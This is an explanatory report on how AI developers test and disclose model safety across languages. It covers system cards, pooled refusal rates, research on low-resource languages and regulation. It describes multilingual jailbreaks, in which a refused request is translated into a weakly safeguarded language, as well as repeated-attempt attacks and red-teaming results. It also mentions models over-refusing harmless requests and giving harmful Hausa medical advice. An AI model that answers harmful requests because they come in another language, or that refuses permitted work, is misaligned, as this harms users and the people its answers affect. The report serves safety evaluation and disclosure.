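# Deciding whether to release an AI model in languages that have not been safety-tested

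## How models come to speak languages nobody has tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and converse in far more languages than their developers have tested for safety. Someone who types a question in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel, will probably get an answer, but the developer may never have checked what the model tells people in Hausa. The developer therefore has to decide, for each untested language, whether to let people use the model in it and on what terms.

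### From web text to safety training

A model learns languages during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next fragment well. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. W3Techs (2026) finds that English is the language of 49.7% of the websites whose language is known, and Common Crawl says its own data "has always been biased towards English". But the web is so large that even a language with a tiny share of it can have a lot of text there.

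Developers rarely choose a model's training languages one by one. *FineWeb2* (2025), a public collection of training text, covers more than 1,000 languages. It draws on almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, and its software sets the filters for each language from that language's own statistics. Other languages get in even when developers intend to use only English. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) searched the training text of supposedly English-only models. They found that less than 1% of it was in other languages, but that this still amounted to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The more text a model had seen in a language, the better it did in that language.

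Safety training comes afterwards. Developers show the model examples of good answers and of refusals to harmful requests, and reward it for answering in the same way. People have to write, translate or grade those examples, so safety training covers far fewer languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* that researchers develop and validate the techniques almost exclusively on English and other languages with plenty of data. Meta states in its *Responsible Use Guide* that Llama 3.1 supports eight languages and that the company did no safety tuning for others.

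Some of the training carries over anyway, because a model handles different languages partly with the same internal machinery. How much carries over is hard to say. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied one part of this, the model's character as an assistant, in Qwen3-32B, an open model from China. For each of 31 languages, they computed the direction in the model's internal activations that separates its normal behaviour as a helpful assistant from its behaviour when playing another character. Two separate runs in English gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.969 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The similarity to English was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili, and it rose with a language's share of web text. In languages with little text, the model's default state also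 lay closer to the role-playing end. These results call for caution because Chinese broke the pattern, no human checked the machine-translated prompts, and an assistant's character is only indirect evidence about safety. Still, it seems unwise to assume that a model tested in English will behave like the same assistant in Swahili.

### Four lists of languages

When a company announces that a model "supports 140 languages", the number can mean several things. Four lists of languages are relevant, and Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, shows how much they can differ.

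| List | What puts a language on it | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages the model can produce | Enough text in pretraining | Some unknown part of the 200 languages in its pretraining text |
| Languages the product accepts | Nobody has blocked them | Up to whoever runs the service |
| Supported languages | The developer's declaration | 12 |
| Tested languages | A safety evaluation in that language | Meta mentions multilingual tests without naming the languages |

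The first list is the vaguest. Meta reports more than a billion tokens each for over 100 of the 200 languages, so the rest have fewer, and no threshold defines when a model "has" a language. The second list is usually as long as the first, because a text box accepts any script unless the company adds a step to detect the language and reject some. NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025), a copy of Meta's own description of the model, includes suggested standing instructions that list the twelve languages Llama 4 speaks and then tell it to reply in whatever language the user writes, without limiting it to those twelve.

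A supported language is one the developer says the product is meant to work in, whether or not anyone has tested the product's safety in that language. Support can vary by feature. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists twelve supported languages for text in Llama 4, but only English for images. Developers sometimes use the word inconsistently. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* opens with "multilingual support in over 140 languages" but later gives 35 or more as the number supported out of the box and 140 as the number in pretraining.

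The fourth list matters most for safety and is the hardest to find. Developers publish what they know of it in a system card, or model card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to Google's *gemma-3-270m*, the card for the earlier Gemma 3 family, the models support over 140 languages but were evaluated for safety using only English prompts. A language is untested if the model can use it but the developer has no reliable safety evaluation for it. By that definition, nearly every language Gemma 3 supported was untested at release, unless Google had unpublished results.

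### The layers of protection

The model's training is one of several safeguards. Another is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Many companies add a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is a separate classifier that screens requests or answers for harmful content. Staff also read complaints and flagged conversations, and testers do red-teaming, which means trying to make the model produce harmful output.

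Each layer can fail differently in a new language. The model may not recognise a harmful request that it would decline in English, or it may decline in sentences that speakers of the language can't understand. It may follow an English system prompt less reliably when the conversation moves to another language. A guard model that does not work in the language may allow everything, or block harmless questions. User complaints written in Hausa, for example, are of little use if nobody at the company can read them.

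Developers usually combine safety layers so that one catches what another misses. This works best when the layers fail for different reasons. In an untested language they are likely to fail together, because they all depend on text in that language and people who know it, and both are scarce. Published results can hide this problem. Google DeepMind ran its Gemma 4 safety tests with the filters off, so the results cover only the model and don't show how well a filter would work in, say, Amharic. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the outer layers exist only if the person running the model adds them. In the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta warns that the model may write in languages in which it does not meet the company's thresholds for safety and helpfulness, and strongly discourages developers from using those languages without further work.

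### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers sort languages by how much digital text exists in them, and call a language low-resource if it has little text to train on, however many people speak it. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, yet *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) lists only 487,000 words from the Hausa pages of a Nigerian newspaper, fewer than in *War and Peace*, and 157,000 from the BBC's Hausa service. Fongbe, a language of Benin, has about one fortieth as much text as Hausa.

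*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Yoo and colleagues use the same thresholds. The results can be surprising. By the shares in *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of models' grammar and translation, Czech (1.15%) is high-resource, while Korean (0.84%) and Arabic (0.65%) are medium-resource. Tagalog has only 0.010%, because the Philippine internet is mostly in English. A language's class also doesn't determine whether a model supports it. Llama 4's twelve supported languages include Tagalog but not Czech.

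In 2020, Joshi and colleagues proposed a second scheme, which sorts languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data they have. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) objects that the scheme measures raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages, which is often a poor guide to the text a model is trained on, and argues that Common Crawl would be a better measure. The volume of text is also an imperfect measure, because the text collected for smaller languages is more often of low quality.

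The label "low-resource" is vague without a number. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that researchers had applied it to 1,073 languages, with between a few hundred and over a billion speakers. They also scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the data, models, tests and reference works available for each, and 6,012 scored below 10. For most of the world's languages, then, a developer who wants to test safety has almost no existing resources to use.

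### Harm to speakers and harm through the language

A man in Kano who is two months into tuberculosis treatment and feels well might ask a chatbot in Hausa whether he can stop taking his pills. He should not, because the standard course lasts six months and stopping early is a main cause of drug resistance. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models a question like his and eleven others about tuberculosis, malaria and sickle cell disease, in both English and Hausa. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from −1 (actively harmful) to 2 (correct). The five small models, which can run on a local computer, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The one frontier model's average fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa.

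The bad answers took several forms. One model gave no answer to most of the Hausa questions. Llama 3.1, which does not support Hausa, answered a fair number of them in Swahili, an unrelated language. Other models confidently gave wrong advice. The man in Kano would notice silence or Swahili, but he would have no warning that a fluent Hausa sentence telling him he may stop was wrong. The study cannot establish a failure rate for Hausa, because it covers only 128 answers and the scorers had no clinical training. It does show why developers should not take "untested" to mean "unsafe", since the same question can get a good answer from one model and a dangerous one from another, and developers cannot predict which from English results.

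The other kind of harm can affect people who have never heard of the language. If a model refuses a request in English for help with a crime, the person can translate the request into a language where the safeguards are weaker, then translate the answer back. Kanepajs and colleagues call this a multilingual jailbreak. Because the attacker doesn't need to speak the language, this risk doesn't depend on how many people speak it. Harm to speakers, by contrast, grows with the number of people who use the language and also depends on what they ask about.

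A developer who reduces one harm can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Kanepajs and colleagues cite two examples. Telling a model to "think in English" may make it safer but less useful on matters specific to the language, and training a model on safety examples it had generated led it to refuse more harmless requests. Improving a model's Hausa also helps the patient while making its answers more useful to someone with bad intentions.

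Tests that count only refusals can miss the harm to speakers. When Lemofouet and colleagues gave 500 harmful Hausa requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, all of its responses were counted as refusals. But it looked safe because it wrote Hausa badly. It often did not respond to the content of the Hausa at all, and 96% of its refusals were of low quality. In the health study, a version of the same model was among those that most often gave harmful answers in Hausa.

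### How little of the research looks beyond English

Outside researchers have not filled the gap in safety testing, because their work also concentrates on English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) gathered nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", all from the main family of computational linguistics conferences and workshops, and dropped the 28% that were off topic. Among the rest, English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. The imbalance also grew, with English-only papers outnumbering all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024.

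Smaller languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages, so readers can learn little about Afrikaans from it. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so a reader could easily assume their findings apply to every language. Yong and colleagues also looked at 24 top-ranking models with published reports. Twenty supported many languages, and the reports for five described both safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

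The survey leaves out other conferences, companies' unpublished work, and anything after 2024. Several of the studies above appeared in 2026 and cover the languages it found neglected. But for most untested languages, a developer will probably still find no outside safety research to use.

### What a developer can do

A developer has roughly five options for an untested language. It can serve the language like any other, which is also what happens if nobody makes a decision. It can serve the language with a notice that safety has not been checked there. It can restrict the service, for instance by allowing translation and letter-writing but declining medical questions. It can use a staged rollout, starting with a few users or uses and adding more only if the last step went well. Or it can decline every request in the language until somebody has tested it. This last option appears to be rare.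 In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no documented case in which a developer had cut off a language entirely, although companies had restricted particular abilities such as image generation and singing.

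## What developers disclose about the languages they tested

A system card is usually the main public record of which languages a developer tested for safety. Anthropic's cards for its recent models run to about 200 pages, and the list of languages takes up one line in a section on harmful requests. A reader who finds that line still has to work out which tests it applies to, which version of the product the developer tested, and whether each language has its own result.

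### Anthropic's seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, is a useful example because it names the languages Anthropic tested. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to organisations it has vetted, with looser safeguards.

Anthropic lists seven languages for its single-turn tests, in which the tester sends one request and grades one answer: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic sent harmful requests in 16 policy areas. The harmless response rate, the share of answers that did not help with the harm, was 94.67% on the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products, and 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. To measure over-refusal, Anthropic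 also sent acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. The model declined none of them on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai.

In Hindi, Claude's failure rate was 5.33% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. The results differ because claude.ai has a system prompt with safety instructions and the API test had none. A company that builds a Hindi advice service on the API starts from the higher failure rate and has to write its own instructions to lower it. The 99.53% safety figure for Hindi applies only to claude.ai.

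The failures are also less serious than they may sound. Anthropic says it grades this test conservatively. In one response counted as a failure, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Neither figure includes the additional safeguards in the live product, such as real-time monitoring, either. So 5.33% probably overestimates how often a person would get seriously harmful help, though nobody can say by how much in any one language.

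The seven languages use six writing systems, and none of the languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds. Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Indonesian and Swahili are missing. Unless Anthropic has unpublished results, this model is untested in those languages, though it probably handles Spanish very well.

Even when a developer lists a language, the name may not make clear what was tested. "Arabic" could mean the formal written language or the very different Arabic spoken in Casablanca. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, and a test in Devanagari, the standard script, might not cover them. It also matters whether the testers wrote the requests in Hindi or translated them from English, since translated requests tend to describe problems an American would have.

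A card can also appear to cover more languages than it does, because developers test what a model can do in more languages than they test for safety. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports multilingual results on GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE, which are sets of exam-style questions. A good score in a language shows that the model understands it and knows some facts, but not that the model would decline to help with a crime. If anything, a high score in a language with no safety test is a reason for more concern, since the model would be more useful in that language to someone with bad intentions.

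The wrong answers about tuberculosis that Gabriel and colleagues found in Hausa are a safety problem for the patient, but Anthropic puts its healthcare tests under capabilities too. A reader who looks only at the safeguards chapter would miss those tests.

### What an average over languages can hide

Anthropic gives one rate for all seven languages together. If a model scored 99% in six languages and 85% in the seventh, the average would still be 97%, even though speakers of the seventh language would see failures fifteen times as often as everyone else. The weak language would be even harder to notice if it made up only 2% of the test requests, because the average would then be 98.7%.

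A pooled rate limits how poorly a model can perform in its worst language. If *n* languages supply equal numbers of requests and the pooled rate is *p*, the lowest possible rate in any one language is 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), which occurs when all the failures are in that language. The following table applies this formula to several of the single-turn results for Fable 5.1, assuming that all seven languages supplied equal numbers of requests.

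| Test | Product | Pooled harmless rate | Lowest possible rate in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | API | 94.67% | 62.7% |
| All 16 policy areas | claude.ai | 99.53% | 96.7% |
| Disordered eating | API | 95.69% | 69.8% |
| Disordered eating | claude.ai | 99.43% | 96.0% |
| Suicide and self-harm | API | 99.30% | 95.1% |
| Child safety | API | 99.90% | 99.3% |

The pooled figure for claude.ai is quite informative. If the languages have equal shares, no tested language can be much below 97% on the whole set. The pooled figure for the API is barely informative, since a rate of 63% in Hindi and 100% everywhere else would produce the same number. The API's over-refusal result is more informative still than the claude.ai figure, because if the model declined none of the acceptable requests overall, it declined none in any language.

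The limits are extremes, and there is no evidence that any language is near them. Anthropic compares the result with Claude Opus 5's score of 96.34% and attributes most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs, and smaller parts to disordered eating and targeted violence. That suggests the topic matters more than the language. But failures could still be concentrated in certain topics in certain languages. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. If each has the same number of requests, a model with a 5.33% failure rate could fail every request in five combinations and almost every request in a sixth. It might do much worse on drug requests in Hindi than in English, and the average would not show it.

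One good reason to pool results is that small samples give unreliable figures. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.73 points for the API result. If this is an ordinary 95% interval and the answers are independent, it implies about 3,600 answers, or roughly 520 per language. (If it is a standard error, the total is nearer 950.) With 520 answers, one language's rate would have a margin of about ±2 points, which is good enough to publish. With the roughly 32 answers for one language in one policy area, the margin would be about ±8 points, and a table of all 112 combinations would be mostly noise. So Anthropic could probably report rates by language, but would need much larger tests to report them for each combination of language and policy area.

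Whether an average is the right summary depends on which harm the reader has in mind. A Hindi speaker cares about the rate in Hindi, while someone who wants help with a crime and has a translation program can pick whichever language works best. In the example with six languages at 99% and one at 85%, the average failure rate is 3%, which describes neither person's situation. The person seeking help with a crime would succeed 15% of the time by using the weakest language, or about 20% of the time by trying the same request once in each of the seven, if the chances are independent.

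### Longer conversations and dangerous capabilities

Many of the conversations that go wrong do so gradually, and Anthropic tests for this with multi-turn evaluations. Its policy experts describe a fictional user's character, aims and tactics, an older Claude model plays the user, and graders judge whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic names no language in its description of these tests. The table captions suggest that they may cover fewer languages than the single-turn tests. Under the single-turn tables for child safety and for suicide and self-harm, Anthropic notes that the results "include all tested languages", but it does not note this under the multi-turn tables.

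This gap is serious because the model does much worse in long conversations. On the API, Fable 5.1's harmless rate for single requests about suicide and self-harm is 99.30%, but it behaved appropriately in only 60% of multi-turn conversations. On claude.ai, the multi-turn figure is 94%. The two kinds of test are graded differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the model is clearly most likely to fail in long conversations. Someone in distress would also be likely to use their first language in these conversations, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the multi-turn results hold for Hindi or Korean, let alone Hausa.

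Adding languages would be harder here than in the single-turn tests. The 60% figure has a margin of ±14 points, which corresponds to fewer than 50 conversations if it is a 95% interval. Dividing those among seven languages would leave about seven each. For a new test of covert political influence campaigns, Anthropic wrote sixteen scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. In one scenario, the task is to adapt a government's messages for new audiences, which often means translating them, so it would be natural to run that scenario in several languages.

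Some of the support the model offers is specific to a country as well as a language. In the claude.ai system prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to refer people with signs of an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation. An answer in Hindi that gives this number would pass a test for harm but be of little use to a teenager in Lucknow. Similarly, one of the bias tests uses BBQ, a set of questions that researchers wrote in English about stereotypes common in the United States, so a good score is little evidence about prejudice between castes or between ethnic groups in Nigeria.

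For cybersecurity, Anthropic describes several rounds of outside red-teaming. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks out of Fable 5.1, and did not succeed with that model alone. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could weaponize. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got useful information for two of 200 harmful or borderline questions. These are strong results, but the descriptions name no human language, so it is unclear whether they cover multilingual jailbreaks. Anthropic could clarify this by adding a sentence on whether the testers switched languages or worked only in English.

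Leaving out the test languages matters more for these tests than for most, because much of the protection comes from classifiers around the model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers catch essentially every harmful request in its evaluation. If those requests were all in English, the result is little evidence of how well the classifiers work in Yoruba.

### OpenAI's unnamed languages

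OpenAI tests in several languages but has said less about which ones. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI described two sets of safety tests, an older one that its models had nearly mastered and a harder one called Production Benchmarks, made up of conversations representative of real use. It said both "cover multiple languages", but readers can't tell how many languages that means or what share of the conversations are not in English.

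OpenAI's approach is better than Anthropic's in one respect. The Production Benchmarks are mostly long conversations, so OpenAI had multi-turn tests in more than one language, while Anthropic's list of languages, which includes Hindi, applies to single requests. Neither company tells developers how its model handles a long conversation in Hindi, because Anthropic's list doesn't cover long conversations and OpenAI doesn't name Hindi.

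OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) continues to use Production Benchmarks. OpenAI breaks results down by type of harm and names no languages in the sections on harmful requests, users under 18, image inputs and jailbreaks. It reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety evaluations. Most of these evaluations, like Anthropic's, tested the model without the surrounding safeguards.

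OpenAI built the benchmark from difficult cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, and it warns that the resulting error rates are higher than in ordinary use. But a company can collect only the failures it notices. If few people at OpenAI can read Hausa, and the automatic graders are weak in it, then failures in Hausa are less likely to reach the benchmark. Tests made from real conversations may therefore cover widely spoken languages well and leave out those in which nobody is checking for failures. This is an inference about the method, and OpenAI could disprove it by publishing the number of conversations in each language.

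One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests shows a better way to report results. An automated attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. OpenAI scores the test this way because a real attacker can keep trying. Developers could score results across languages the same way, counting a model as safe against a request only if it declines the request in every language tested. The score would then reflect what an attacker with a translation program could do, and one weak language would lower it sharply.

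### Google and Meta

Google reports "Multilingual Safety" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026, as a single number that gives the change from an earlier model. This is useful to Google's engineers, who know the earlier model's score, but outsiders can learn little from it. An improvement of one percentage point could be from 98% to 99% or from 60% to 61%. The figure also does not show which languages improved, and some languages can get worse even when the average improves.

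Google says it tested Gemma 3's safety only in English. That is poor coverage, but the disclosure is good because it makes clear that Google did not test the other languages. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind gives two numbers, over 140 languages and 35 or more, but both describe capability. A hospital in Addis Ababa cannot learn from them whether anyone has checked the safety of the model's answers in Amharic.

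Meta lists twelve supported languages for Llama 4 (Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese) and treats use in any other language as out of scope. Meta says developers may adapt the model to other languages but are then responsible for making sure it is safe.

Meta therefore doesn't support 188 of the 200 languages in the pretraining text. A developer in Nairobi who reads the clause will know that they are responsible for using the model in Swahili. But Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so the clause doesn't stop it from answering in Swahili, and the person asking the question has almost certainly never read the clause. The developer also gets no test results. Even for Tagalog, one of the twelve supported languages, Meta doesn't say whether it ran a safety test.

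Outsiders can learn something different from each of these disclosures. Anthropic's list identifies languages that had at least one kind of test. Meta's clause shows where the company thinks its responsibility ends. Google's statement about Gemma 3 rules out a mistaken assumption. Anthropic's list is the most helpful to a developer deciding about one of the seven languages, but none of the disclosures helps much with any other language.

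### How quickly a card goes out of date

Each system card describes one version of a model, and developers release new versions every few weeks. Anthropic published cards for Opus 5 on July 24, 2026 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra.

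Newer models can do worse than older ones on some safety tests. Fable 5.1 had a lower harmless response rate on the API than the older Opus 5, mainly on illegal drugs. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 was also slightly below Opus 5, mainly on the same topic. If the average rate can fall between versions, the rate in one language can fall even further. A company that tested Opus 5 thoroughly in Bengali would need to repeat at least part of the test before moving to Opus 5.5.

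Comparing figures from two different cards is usually a mistake, because both Anthropic and OpenAI change their tests and graders between releases. Anthropic reruns older models on the current tests, so the figures within one table are comparable, and it notes that they differ from those in earlier cards. OpenAI gives a similar warning. Comparing numbers from the same card is a more reliable way to tell whether a model has improved.

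The general statements change much less. In the cards for both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that Claude usually answers in the user's language and that "output quality varies by language". Anthropic has put this warning in the summary of training, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the newest card's summary and earlier ones. The warning is true, but it applies equally to French and Fongbe, so nobody can base a decision on it.

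### Promises and legal duties

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a group of AI developers made voluntary commitments that included strengthening their evaluations across languages and cultures. This is the industry's most direct promise on multilingual testing. Its value depends on what the companies publish, because a company can test more languages and keep the results to itself. If a company's later system cards list a new language, or give a separate result for one already listed, that would be evidence that it had acted on the commitment.

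Two sets of rules apply to the largest developers, and Anthropic says that its compliance framework covers both. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a short report that lists the languages the model supports. A system card can serve as the report. The list covers supported languages, which the developer chooses, so a company could comply by listing 50 languages after testing the model's safety in only one.

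The Fable 5.1 card's introduction describes Claude as multilingual and gives no list of supported languages, though Anthropic may publish one elsewhere. The only list in the card's main safety tests names the seven languages tested, without declaring them supported.

The act also requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. This definition would cover someone getting help with a biological weapon by translating the request. It would not cover a thousand people in Kano who each stopped tuberculosis treatment because of a chatbot, since each case would be a separate incident.

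The other set of rules is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concentrates on large-scale risks. Signatories must always assess four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They send detailed reports on each model to the EU's AI Office but publish summaries only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore learn more about a company's language coverage than the public does. That could help with multilingual jailbreaks, which are mainly a problem for regulators and developers, but it is less useful to a clinic or ministry deciding whether to let people use a model in their own language.

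Both sets of rules focus more on harm done through a language than on harm to its speakers. Legislators chose this focus to limit the burden on companies and concentrate on the worst outcomes. As a result, the law puts little pressure on companies to publish how a model handles ordinary medical, legal or financial questions in a smaller language. For now, publication depends on what companies volunteer and what customers ask for.

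### What a better disclosure would look like

A developer could answer most of an outsider's questions with one table in which each row covers one language and one harm. The rows below use invented figures for an imaginary model.

| Language | Harm | Test method | Grader | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Help with crime or violence | Single requests written by policy staff | LLM judge; people checked 200 | 1,000 | 98% harmless (±0.9) |
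| Hindi, Devanagari | Help with crime or violence | Same requests, translated and corrected by Hindi speakers | LLM judge; two Hindi speakers checked 200 | 1,000 | 96% harmless (±1.2) |
| Hindi, Latin letters | Help with crime or violence | None | None | 0 | Not tested |
| Hausa | Help with weapons | English requests, machine-translated | Weapons specialist with a translator | 300 | 97% harmless (±1.9) |
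| Hausa | Wrong medical advice | Questions written in Hausa by nurses | Two Hausa-speaking doctors | 150 | 81% safe (±6.3) |
| Hausa | Self-harm, long conversation | None | None | 0 | Not tested |

Someone running a service in northern Nigeria could act on this table. The model seems to resist requests for weapons in Hausa about as well as it resists other harmful requests in English. Its medical advice is unsafe about one time in five, so the service should probably decline medical questions or send them to a nurse. The table shows that there is no information on self-harm. Pooling the same evidence would reduce it to a single percentage in the nineties.

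The table includes method and grader columns because two results of 96% can deserve different amounts of trust. Machine-translated requests are a reasonable way to imitate an attacker who doesn't speak Hausa, but they poorly represent what a Hausa-speaking patient would write. An LLM judge can be unreliable in a language it handles poorly, so the developer should say how many of its grades people checked and how often they agreed with it. Readers also need the number of answers to judge whether a difference between two languages is real. With 150 answers, 81% and 85% are too close to tell apart.

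Anthropic could already fill in much of the first three columns for its seven languages, and splitting its existing results by language would take little extra work. Publishing the empty rows would take no extra work, but companies might be least willing to include them, because a long list of languages marked "not tested" looks bad beside a competitor's claim to support 140.

A more serious objection is that such a table would show attackers which languages to target, for example if a developer published that its model resists weapons requests 99% of the time in English and 80% in Zulu. The objection has some force for the most dangerous subjects, but a determined attacker can find the weak languages anyway, because translating a request into twenty languages takes minutes and costs almost nothing. A developer could still withhold the figures for those subjects until it has fixed the problem,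 and show them to outside evaluators in the meantime. Anthropic already uses external evaluators for its most serious risks, and says their findings contribute to its decisions on whether to launch.

The objection doesn't apply to medical advice. Knowing that a model gives bad answers about tuberculosis in Hausa is no use to an attacker, but it would be very useful to patients, clinics and the companies that serve them.

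## What is known about safety outside the tested languages

If a system card has no results for a language, a developer has to infer the model's safety in it from research on other languages, and usually on other models. For years, that research supported a simple rule: expect models to be less safe in languages with less training text. The rule still works fairly well for small models, but the safety of large models is now easier to predict from the model than from the language.

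### The early findings

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got them past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, 79% of the time. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, puts the rate for high-resource languages below 15%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) puts the rate for English under 1%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user was not trying to get around the safeguards.

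Researchers still cite these figures, which show how bad the problem can get. But the figures come from models that developers have long since replaced, so they are not estimates for a model a company would launch today.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model's failure rate in a language can reflect several causes. The model may be unsafe in every language, the test requests may be hard to recognise as harmful, or they may be badly translated. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these causes with a method that exam designers use to tell a weak student from a hard question. They tested only 16 models, from five companies, but ran them at different randomness settings to get 61 configurations. They sent each configuration 315 harmful requests in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and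 Javanese, and repeated each request ten times, collecting 1.9 million answers.

The method estimates four quantities:

- the model's robustness, or how reliably it answers safely in general
- the request's hardness, judged from the English version
- the language's difficulty, which applies to every request in that language
- the gap for one request in one language, which is the difficulty left over after the other three

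The chance of a safe answer depends on the model's robustness minus three difficulties: that of the request, that of the language, and any extra difficulty of that request in that language. In the simplest version, a model whose robustness exceeds a request's difficulty by 3 answers safely 95% of the time in English. If another language adds a difficulty of 1, the difference falls to 2 and the rate to 88%. If the request also sounds less threatening in translation, and that adds another 2, the difference falls to 0 and the rate to 50%. The full version also lets a model be stronger or weaker in a particular language.

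In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 22 of the 61 model configurations failed most often in English, although the researchers had expected low-resource languages to do worst. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Most models were tested at four settings, so these represent about six models. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The GPT models often showed the older pattern, with the highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, including eight GPT configurations. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is safest in English.

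Language was a weak predictor. Zhang and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on language alone scored 0.531, while their full method scored 0.940. The model and the request mattered far more than the language.

A language's average can still hide problems with particular requests. In Javanese, 44% of the requests were harder than in English even after allowing for the overall difference between the two languages, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more often in requests about theft and weapons than in requests about abstract subjects such as discrimination. Bad translation caused some of the extreme cases. For example, one translator had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which no model should refuse. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall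 variation in the gaps.

Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one attempt to the next, which matters when someone keeps trying. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, someone who sends the same request ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Twelve South Asian languages

For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 requests about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, a quarter of them harmless, and had native speakers translate them into 12 South Asian languages. They put the requests to ten models, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to all 12 versions of a request got the same label only 12.8% of the time.

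The 12.8% agreement rate sounds worse than it is, partly because a refusal in Tamil and a harmless explanation in Hindi count as a disagreement, although neither hurts anyone. Even if each language independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all twelve would get it only about 12% of the time (0.84^12 ≈ 0.12). Some of the disagreement must also come from the judge, whose labels matched those of human reviewers only moderately well (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also give each model a consistency score, from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3. That must be a looser measure, since every model scores far above 12.8%.

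Safety differed more between models than between languages. About 1% of Grok-3's answers and 3% of Claude Sonnet 4's were unsafe, compared with nearly 50% for Qwen 1.5, a small older model. Within a single model, the share of safe answers typically varied by 4 to 14 percentage points across languages. Qwen 1.5 had one of the smallest variations because it did badly in every language, so a small variation does not show that a model is safe.

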